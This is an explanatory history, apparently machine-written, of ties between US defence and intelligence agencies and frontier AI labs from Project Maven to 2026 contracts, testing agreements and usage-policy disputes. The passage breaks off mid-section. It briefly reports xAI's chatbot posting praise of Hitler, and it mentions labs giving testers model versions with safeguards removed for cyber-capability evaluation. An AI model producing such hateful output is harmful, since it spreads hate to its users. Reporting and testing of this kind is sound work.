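# Government-lab relations in AI: close collaboration between security agencies and AI developers without shared goals

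## The agencies, the companies and the kinds of tie between them

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. The country's defence and intelligence agencies buy and test those models, and increasingly work with the companies. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs that a company trains on vast amounts of text and other data until they can summarise documents, write software and find weaknesses in computer systems. Armies and spy services have obvious uses for these models and reason to worry about who else has them.

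Dealings between security agencies and AI developers became a public matter with Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied commercial image recognition to drone footage. Contact between them has multiplied since then, but agreement has not grown as much. By late 2026, government testers were examining unreleased models, while Anthropic, which supplied some of them, was fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

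### The agencies

The Pentagon is the US defence department, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for spreading data analysis and AI through the armed forces, "from the boardroom to the battlefield", as the CDAO (2025) put it when announcing awards to four AI companies. The Pentagon mostly wants those companies to provide models that commanders can use for anything the law allows, and to give it early access to the newest ones. It also wants a choice of suppliers. After falling out with Anthropic, it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to a June article in Fortune (2026).

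The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Both jobs give it an interest in models that can find flaws in software. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies the agency was talking to or the models it already used. Such secrecy is normal for the NSA, and it also gives the agency an interest in suppliers who can keep quiet.

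The third body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much less military than the first two. It tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation, pro-science". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure both in use and from adversaries. Most of these aims also suit AI labs' commercial interests.

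The CDAO and CAISI both have new names. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and some were still using the old term in December, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The Pentagon renamed the CDAO in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026). NIST's website now lists CAISI as CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" at the end of its full name. Nearly all the important contracts and agreements predate the order, so the older names are more practical.

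### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The ones that matter most in this history are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

The companies want revenue, but the Pentagon's direct payments are a small part of it. A February article in Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract with its expected revenue of at least $18 billion for the year. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount within that year, it would have been about 1 per cent of revenue. Companies have more money at risk from what other customers and investors conclude from their standing with the government. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation,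 warned that government action against it could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the eventual outcome.

Employees belong on that list because few people can train a frontier model, rival labs want to hire them, and some of them object to military work.

Some AI companies also state safety aims. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Lawyers list risks very broadly in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what motivates the company, but it fits with years of similar statements by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Concern about safety does not imply reluctance to work with the military,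 and some labs have been openly keen to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2025 that the company would "really want to engage in national security areas" (Newsio, 2025).

### Five kinds of tie

The most visible tie is the supply contract, under which an agency pays to use a model or to have work done on one. The standard example is the CDAO's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Agencies can also get models through a third company. Anthropic said in late 2024 that it would provide its models to defence and intelligence agencies with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Amazon, which rents out computing power.

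In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the developer offers it to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024, as MeriTalk noted, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give testers a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to help with one. Sharing such a version takes considerable trust, and it gives the government knowledge that ordinary customers never get.

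Agencies and labs also exchange threat information. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced an AI Security Center that would draw on foreign intelligence and "help industry understand the threats against their intellectual property", MeriTalk reported. If the NSA learned that a foreign service was trying to steal a lab's model, for instance, the centre could warn the lab. Labs can also inform agencies, since they can see some of the people who try to misuse their products.

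Staff move between the agencies and the companies. General Nakasone, for example, had left the NSA and was on OpenAI's board by April 2025. People who make this move bring contacts, habits of mind and sometimes a security clearance, but not their old employer's authority.

The last kind of tie is help with infrastructure or security, where one side helps to run or protect the other's systems. OpenAI offers government cyber defenders a service called Daybreak Access, which it says has made them better at finding software flaws and analysing malware. In the other direction, the NSA's AI centre, described under its new name in the agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, works with industry to protect training data and models from attack and theft.

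These ties overlap, and officials do not always make clear which one they mean. Defense One pointed out that when Kosiba asked for "access", the word could have meant using a model through a service that the company controls, installing a version inside a government system, or borrowing a model to test the security of classified networks. Each leaves the lab with a different amount of control and knowledge. A lab that hosts its own model can see how customers use it and can switch it off. How much of this the lab can still do when the model runs on a classified network, cut off from the public internet, is a separate technical question.

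### What a contract commits anyone to

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard terms, including on pricing and accounting. Companies that have never sold to the government often find it slow and expensive to comply with, so Congress lets the Pentagon use an alternative called an "other transaction agreement". The agreement is binding, but according to a legal explainer on JD Supra, the law defines it mainly as something other than a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement.

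The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explained in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the Pentagon can use these agreements to develop prototypes, including new military applications of commercial technology. Each agreement must meet one of several conditions, usually that a "nontraditional" defence contractor takes a significant part. The label is broad enough to include Microsoft. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award the much larger production work without another competition, so a small prototype agreement can be valuable for the production work it may lead to.

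The Pentagon's use of these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO worries that their flexibility comes with less oversight and transparency. For relations with AI labs, it matters more that the two sides start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate what the agreement will allow. The negotiators have to address the lab's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its model.

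Headlines about these deals usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government can spend under an agreement. Breaking Defense (2019) defines an obligation as money the government commits itself to paying a particular party. An outlay is money it has actually spent. Years into an agreement, the government may have obligated and spent very little of the ceiling.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how far obligated funds can fall below an agreement's stated value. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) valued the agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or 1 per cent, obligated at the time of award. Nine months later the obligated total was still $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract record on a site that compiles federal purchasing data. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a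 year and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar. Anthropic's agreement had the same ceiling and the same amount obligated as of August 2025, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*.

Contracts outside AI can also have headline values far above the money obligated. On the day of the OpenAI award, the Navy announced a $467 million aviation research contract with no money obligated, and GAO found that the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion on a Microsoft headset programme that it had once valued at up to $21.9 billion. Some agreements do commit their full value at once. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* records that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber warfare command, signed an agreement with OpenAI for AI training in October 2025 and obligated the full $3.5 million ceiling. That ceiling is less than a fiftieth of the CDAO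 deal's, but the agreement committed more money.

Reporters often miss the distinction. CDO Magazine's *DOD CDAO Partners with AI Firms to Tackle National Security Risks* (2025) said that the department was "providing the companies with $200 million each", which was not true, at least at that point. The contract records are also incomplete, because they leave out what agencies spend on the same models through firms such as Palantir.

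A third form of purchase is the governmentwide deal, in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates one price for many agencies. In August 2025, the GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1. The GSA says that under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, agencies instead get ChatGPT at a discount and pay for what they use.

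The sum an agency obligates, whether one dollar or $2 million, is a poor guide to how much it might come to rely on a model. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The sum obligated to Anthropic a year earlier would not have suggested that much reliance.

### Closeness and shared goals

Closeness is the amount of contact and dependence between an agency and a lab. Signs of it include contracts, access to models, staff with security clearances and shared secrets. Each pairing of agency and lab has its own degree of closeness. In August 2026 the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier.

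An agency and a company share goals when they agree on what the models are for, which uses are off limits, how fast to develop them and who decides. Close collaboration and shared goals can each exist without the other, as two hypothetical cases illustrate.

Suppose a lab has forty engineers with security clearances, runs its model on an agency's classified network and shows the agency every new system months before release. The agency then asks to use the model to sift through location records it has bought on people inside the United States. The lab refuses, even though its lawyers think this use is legal. The two organisations work very closely together, but they disagree fundamentally about how the model should be used.

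A lab could agree with a security agency about nearly everything even if it had no government business and nobody there had ever met anyone from the agency. Its usage policy might forbid only what the law forbids, its founder might believe that elected officials should decide how soldiers use software, and it might rush each model to market, which would suit an agency worried about China.

Outsiders can easily misread cases of the first sort. Agencies and companies announce their contracts and testing agreements, but a disagreement between them may stay hidden until one side asks for a use that the other will not accept.

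The goals of an agency and a lab can differ on which uses of a model are permitted, as in the case of the location records. They can also differ on what the lab must tell the government about a new model's abilities, what the agency must tell the lab about how it used the model, and what either may tell the public. Pace is another source of disagreement. An agency may want a model in the field while the lab is still testing it, or may want research to slow down because the results threaten its own networks.

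A lab and an agency might approve of every current use of a model and still disagree over who has the final say on the next one, because each holds powers that the other cannot easily check. A lab can withdraw a model that it hosts, and the government can restrict the model's sale. Such restrictions may also affect the government's own staff. When the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled both models for every customer, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

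## 2017 to 2022: Project Maven, Google's withdrawal and the cloud contracts

Security agencies and technology companies were already fighting over commercial products before anyone was buying large AI models. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists documents showing that the agency obtained users' emails and other data from Google, Apple, Microsoft and others through secret orders that the companies were legally required to obey. Later documents showed the NSA and its British counterpart copying data as it moved between Google's own data centres. Google had not known about the copying, and it sped up its work to encrypt its internal traffic.

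The FBI's 2016 case against Apple was about whether the government can make a company change its product. A court ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess an iPhone's passcode without the phone erasing its contents. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, had used the phone. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones. The government dropped the case after an outside party broke into the phone, so the courts never settled the question.

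By June 2018, some of the ill feeling in Silicon Valley after the Snowden revelations had passed, according to Captain Sean Heritage, acting head of the Pentagon's office there. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) quotes him as saying that "a lot of people are willing to work with us". Thousands of Google employees had by then signed a letter saying that they were unwilling to work with the Pentagon.

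### Drone footage and 38 kinds of object

They were objecting to Project Maven, which Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, had set up in April 2017 with the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Military drones were recording far more video than people could watch. A single sensor system, Gorgon Stare, kept 21 analysts busy with 15 per cent of its output, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). Work wanted software to review some of the video, starting with footage from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS).

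People would label objects in many images. An algorithm would learn from those examples to find and classify similar objects in new footage, and would then alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said that it would begin with 38 classes of object and hoped that each analyst would eventually get through two or three times as much work. Cukor said the only way to build such a system was "with commercial partners alongside us," according to the Pentagon's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The team had six members at first and worked in 90-day sprints. Its technology was soon in use against ISIS, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considered remarkable for a defence programme.

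Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". This assurance was limited, because an analyst who spots something with Maven's help can pass it to a commander who decides whether to bomb it. Work later conceded that "it might end up with us taking a shot", but argued that the same footage could also help prevent attacks and errant strikes.

### Google's quiet contract

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that the deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Her emails appear in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

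The money was trivial for Google, but Black expected Maven to lead to more. The emails mention a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, but Black's wording reads more like a forecast for the whole programme. Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to commercial data centres, and called its fast-tracking of Google's cloud security certification "priceless".

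Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist at Google Cloud, worried that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms, but Google said nothing.

Gizmodo and The Intercept broke the story in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was "only" for $9 million, well below the figure in the emails. By April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", The New York Times reported. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. That was around 6 per cent of a workforce of about 70,000. About a dozen people resigned, Fortune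 (2018) reported, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it, The Intercept (2018) reported. She gave the backlash as the reason, according to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Google lost little at the time by giving way. The contract was small, the publicity was bad, and the company was competing for engineers who could easily find work elsewhere, so even a dozen resignations, which would not normally worry a company of its size, mattered.

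### The pledge and its wording

Google published its AI principles days later. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

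The employees' letter had asked for a much broader policy, under which neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The published wording did not clearly require Google to refuse Maven. Software that labels objects in video has many purposes, and a company lawyer could argue that injuring people is not the principal one. Google also said that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a proposed use, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer, a distinction that suited its business of renting out computing power.

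### The case against leaving

Bob Work, who had left government by then, was the most prominent critic of the withdrawal. He said the Pentagon had chosen drone video because it seemed the "absolutely least objectionable" thing to ask of Google. His main argument was that Maven might save the lives of 500 Americans, allies or civilians, and that the employees were ignoring them. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, replied that counting lives saved obscures a technology's less direct effects. Christina Monaco, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the government, thought lives saved were hard to count.

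Work also accused Google of a double standard. The company was opening an AI centre in Beijing, and Work claimed that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center". General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint that December. When asked what to say to Google's employees, he answered, "Hey, we're the good guys" (Garamone 2018, *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge*). Neither man offered evidence that work at the Beijing centre had reached the Chinese military. The charge has some force, but an employee could consistently oppose both the centre and Maven.

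A Reuters commentary, republished by Zawya, argued that the drones would keep flying whatever Google did, so the public should want good software helping to tell terrorists from wedding parties. It said that keeping Google's "competent, skeptical, squeamish engineers in charge" might therefore mean fewer civilian deaths. Josh Marcuse, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, similarly said that AI could be really dangerous and that the Pentagon wanted companies' help to use it safely.

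This argument is right that refusing a contract does not stop the work, but it is less convincing about who was in charge. Google's engineers met the analysts who would use the software and kept improving it, including its user interface, so they could probably have made it more accurate. But Google was a subcontractor, and nothing in the leaked emails suggests its engineers had any say over what the military did with the results.

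### Maven without Google

In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees that another technology company would take over Google's work on Project Maven and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers. Walker did not name the company, but said that it had passed Google's internal ethics review, according to The Intercept (2019). Google would therefore still supply computing power for the programme, although it had stopped writing the image-recognition software.

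Palantir, which had none of Google's hesitation about military work, became the most important supplier. ECS Federal stayed on, and Amazon and Microsoft were among at least 21 companies that contributed. Outsiders can hardly judge whether these suppliers were more or less careful than Google would have been. The government has deleted public records of roughly $200 million in surveillance contracts, including a $142 million Maven contract with ECS Federal, as Poulson found in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. A defence official cited national security exceptions in the purchasing rules.

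Maven's budget rose from an initial $70 million to $221 million in fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon asked for $250 million for the following year, the figure in Black's email. In 2022 the Pentagon announced it was moving the programme to the NGA. By then Maven was processing captured documents and other material as well as images. Palantir's Maven Smart System later combined data from satellites, radar and intercepted communications on one screen, and could send a human's firing decision directly to a weapon. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that system from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and in 2026 US forces used it to choose targets in Iran.

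The protesters feared that software for sorting video would end up helping to kill people, and the programme did move in that direction. Maven's leaders can fairly reply that a person still approves each strike, but this approval is a much weaker safeguard when the software proposes hundreds of targets a day than when it draws boxes around trucks.

### New offices and a commission

The Pentagon sought closer ties with Silicon Valley before Maven began. In 2015 it opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in California to buy commercial technology quickly, and it dropped "Experimental" from the name in 2018. In 2016 it set up the Defense Innovation Board to get advice from technology executives. Eric Schmidt chaired the board and, until early 2018, was also executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His position gave Google a close connection to the Pentagon, but it did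 not persuade the company's engineers to support Maven.

In 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread the use of AI beyond Maven, and soon put Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, in charge of it. The centre became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice-chair. The other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sold cloud services and stood to gain from military spending on AI. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and urged the government to spend far more. The executives and defence officials on the commission were able to agree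 about China, but the commission could not commit the companies' employees to anything.

Commercial obstacles kept AI companies away from the Pentagon more than ethical objections did. Eric Gillespie, founder of the data company Govini, said in 2018 that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon. He blamed the market, saying that venture investors regarded government customers as the "kiss of death" in a business plan. Robert Work sat on Govini's advisory board, so neither man was a neutral observer, but the Pentagon's slow and complicated purchasing was a real obstacle.

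### From one cloud supplier to four

Google's sales team had been hoping for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, under which one company would provide cloud computing for the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018, and the contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*.

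Google dropped out that October, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked certification for parts of the contract. It also said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, according to GZERO Media. So its principles did not rule out all of the work, and a divided contract would have let Google choose the parts it was willing to do.

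Microsoft's employees also asked their company not to bid. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an official had said that the programme would increase the department's "lethality". The employees wanted to know which uses of their technology were off limits. Microsoft bid anyway, and its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that a company that withdrew would have less influence over how the military used new technology. Employees who objected could ask to move to another project.

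Microsoft won the JEDI contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had pressed the Pentagon to reject it because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, but the Pentagon denied this (The Washington Times, 2021). In 2020 a judge halted work on the contract (Tom's Hardware, *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*). The Pentagon cancelled the contract on 6 July 2021, saying that JEDI "no longer meets its needs" and citing changes in its requirements and in the industry (US Department of Defense, 2021). It planned to split the work between Microsoft and Amazon (Nix and Capaccio, 2021).

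In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts run to 2028 and share a ceiling of $9 billion. The companies compete for individual orders, so the Pentagon did not have to promise any of them the bulk of the money.

### Google drops the pledge

Google's place on that contract made it a major military supplier again, though it may never have stopped seeking military work. Its staff handed out sales material at a special operations conference in May 2018, during the Maven protests. In 2021, Google and Amazon won an Israeli government cloud contract.

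On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration weeks earlier. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in developing it. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security".

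Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 it had applied a similar test to technologies that might cause harm, but had ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. After the change, a weapons project could pass if Google judged it worthwhile. A spokesperson would not answer questions about the company's weapons policy, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

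### What each side learned

After Maven, technology executives knew that their own staff could force them out of a contract. Protests soon spread to Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce, as Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* described. Microsoft's response suggests that a company could also refuse its employees' demands and survive. Google later tried to curb employee activism, and told Fortune that the activists were a small but vocal group. Employees had the most power over a small, secret contract that the company could easily afford to lose, and much less success opposing general cloud services, which few engineers could connect to any particular military strike.

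General Shanahan thought the Pentagon had caused some of the trouble itself. He said in FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven* that Maven's leaders had not been open about the project at the start and had let others define it.

The Pentagon also had two reasons to avoid relying on one supplier. Google had shown that a company could withdraw, and JEDI had shown that a losing bidder could delay the whole project if there was only one contract. Hiring four cloud companies dealt with the second problem but only partly with the first, because moving software between companies' clouds takes time and money, and the Pentagon would have to do it while people were still using the software.

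## 2023 to 2025: frontier labs begin defence and intelligence work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military use of its models. The policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Seventeen months later, the company won a Pentagon agreement to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", in the Pentagon's words, quoted by Dawn. Anthropic, Google and xAI had similar agreements within weeks.

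The Pentagon was also cautious at first. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to work out where generative AI, which produces text or images, would be useful and where it would be dangerous. That November the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most products on offer "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", according to The Intercept.

Unnamed sources told Wired that the Pentagon had already tested OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft, which resells them, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. If so, OpenAI's ban did little to stop the Pentagon, which could get the same models through Microsoft.

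### From a ban to exceptions

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy around 10 January 2024 without announcing it. The new policy still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted a clearer document, but would not say whether the rule on harm covered all military use. Felix later added that OpenAI hoped to do some national security work, including building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that defence was attractive because it was lucrative, and that a chatbot could help military analysts interpret data or write code without breaking the new rule.

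Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to contribute to warfighting systems while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. Maven's history supports her objection, which does not depend on how accurate the models are. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, expected the models' biases and false statements to cause more civilian casualties. Her objection becomes somewhat weaker as models become more accurate, although Anthropic later made a version of it about autonomous weapons.

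Anthropic instead kept its general restrictions and, in June 2024, wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies. Anthropic announced that these allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying sabotage campaigns or warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied. According to Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company may grant such exceptions if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. An agency therefore needed Anthropic's approval for a new use.

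For a while, Anthropic mostly agreed to what its government customers asked for. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited an unnamed source who said Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, and to let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

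### Voluntary tests and a presidential memorandum

Under the August 2024 testing agreements, the AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, was to get access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. They gave the government early access to the models but no power to delay their release.

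On 24 October President Biden built on these agreements with the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which made the institute the labs' main contact in government for safety testing. He asked the institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. He gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks, and told the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Companies could still decline to take part.

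Much of the memorandum was about buying AI. Biden wanted to simplify purchasing so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete, and he told agencies to use faster security clearances where they could to bring in AI specialists. He also directed the intelligence agencies to look for foreign threats to American AI companies. The government wanted to test the labs' models for danger, but it was now also a prospective customer and had reason to protect the labs' secrets.

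OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum the same day. It praised the White House for recognising the need for more chips, electricity and data centres, which OpenAI needed with or without military customers. It also said that its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use. The review was internal, so outsiders could not judge how strict it was.

### Llama, Claude and anti-drone systems

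Three announcements followed in about a month, the first from Meta, Facebook's owner, whose Llama models people can download and run on their own computers. Meta's acceptable use policy had ruled out military uses. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, and named 14 partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

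People who obtain Llama can do more or less what they want with it, as Gizmodo noted, and researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted an older version. Meta had no practical means of stopping unauthorised use, so its permission mattered mostly to organisations concerned about legal compliance, such as American contractors, which could now use Llama openly.

Days later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on an Amazon-supported system accredited for secret information. The partners said Claude would find patterns in data, review documents and help officials make decisions quickly, while officials kept the authority to decide. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an insurance company that had used Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and promised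 the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage".

The arrangement let Anthropic start classified work eight months before it had its own Pentagon agreement, but it put another company between Anthropic and the people using its model. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partners' platforms. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic announced the models publicly in June and expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, operational support and strategic planning.

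OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones and counter-drone systems, came closer to combat. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data to help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). Their press release made only vague commitments to "robust oversight" and protocols for trust and accountability.

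Some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would stay confined to drone defence, and asked what would prevent its use against aircraft with people in them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. Executives replied that the work covered only defensive systems meant to save American lives. That is a respectable reason, but it does not answer the question about crewed aircraft. The work is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, six weeks earlier, that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to "destroy property". Anti-drone systems are meant to destroy drones, so OpenAI must have been interpreting its rule narrowly.

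The employees' objections did not stop the partnership. Nothing on the scale of Google's Maven protests happened at OpenAI in 2024.

### The July 2025 agreements

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it announced that it would also give Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps using other software. The prototypes were to help with logistics, intelligence decisions and general "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Before the prototypes were ready, the CDAO was already offering commanders commercial models through an Army service and inside existing systems, including the Maven Smart System.

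The labs also agreed to advise the Pentagon about the dangers of their own future products. The contract papers, which The Intercept sued to obtain and describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The Intercept reported that the Pentagon hoped to "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, disputed that the labs were good at such forecasting. The labs know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but they also hope to sell them, and warning about how powerful the next model will be can help to advertise it.

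xAI was an odd fit with the other three. Six days before the announcement, its chatbot Grok had posted praise of Hitler on Musk's social network, X, and xAI had apologised. The awards were presumably well advanced by then. xAI used the occasion to launch "Grok for Government" and said that federal agencies could now buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

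### Cheap chatbots and GenAI.mil

The labs also sought civilian agencies as customers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each executive agency a year of its products for $1, and Google asked 47 cents per agency. In September xAI asked 42 cents. Anthropic's $1 deal for Claude included technical support and a version cleared for sensitive unclassified work.

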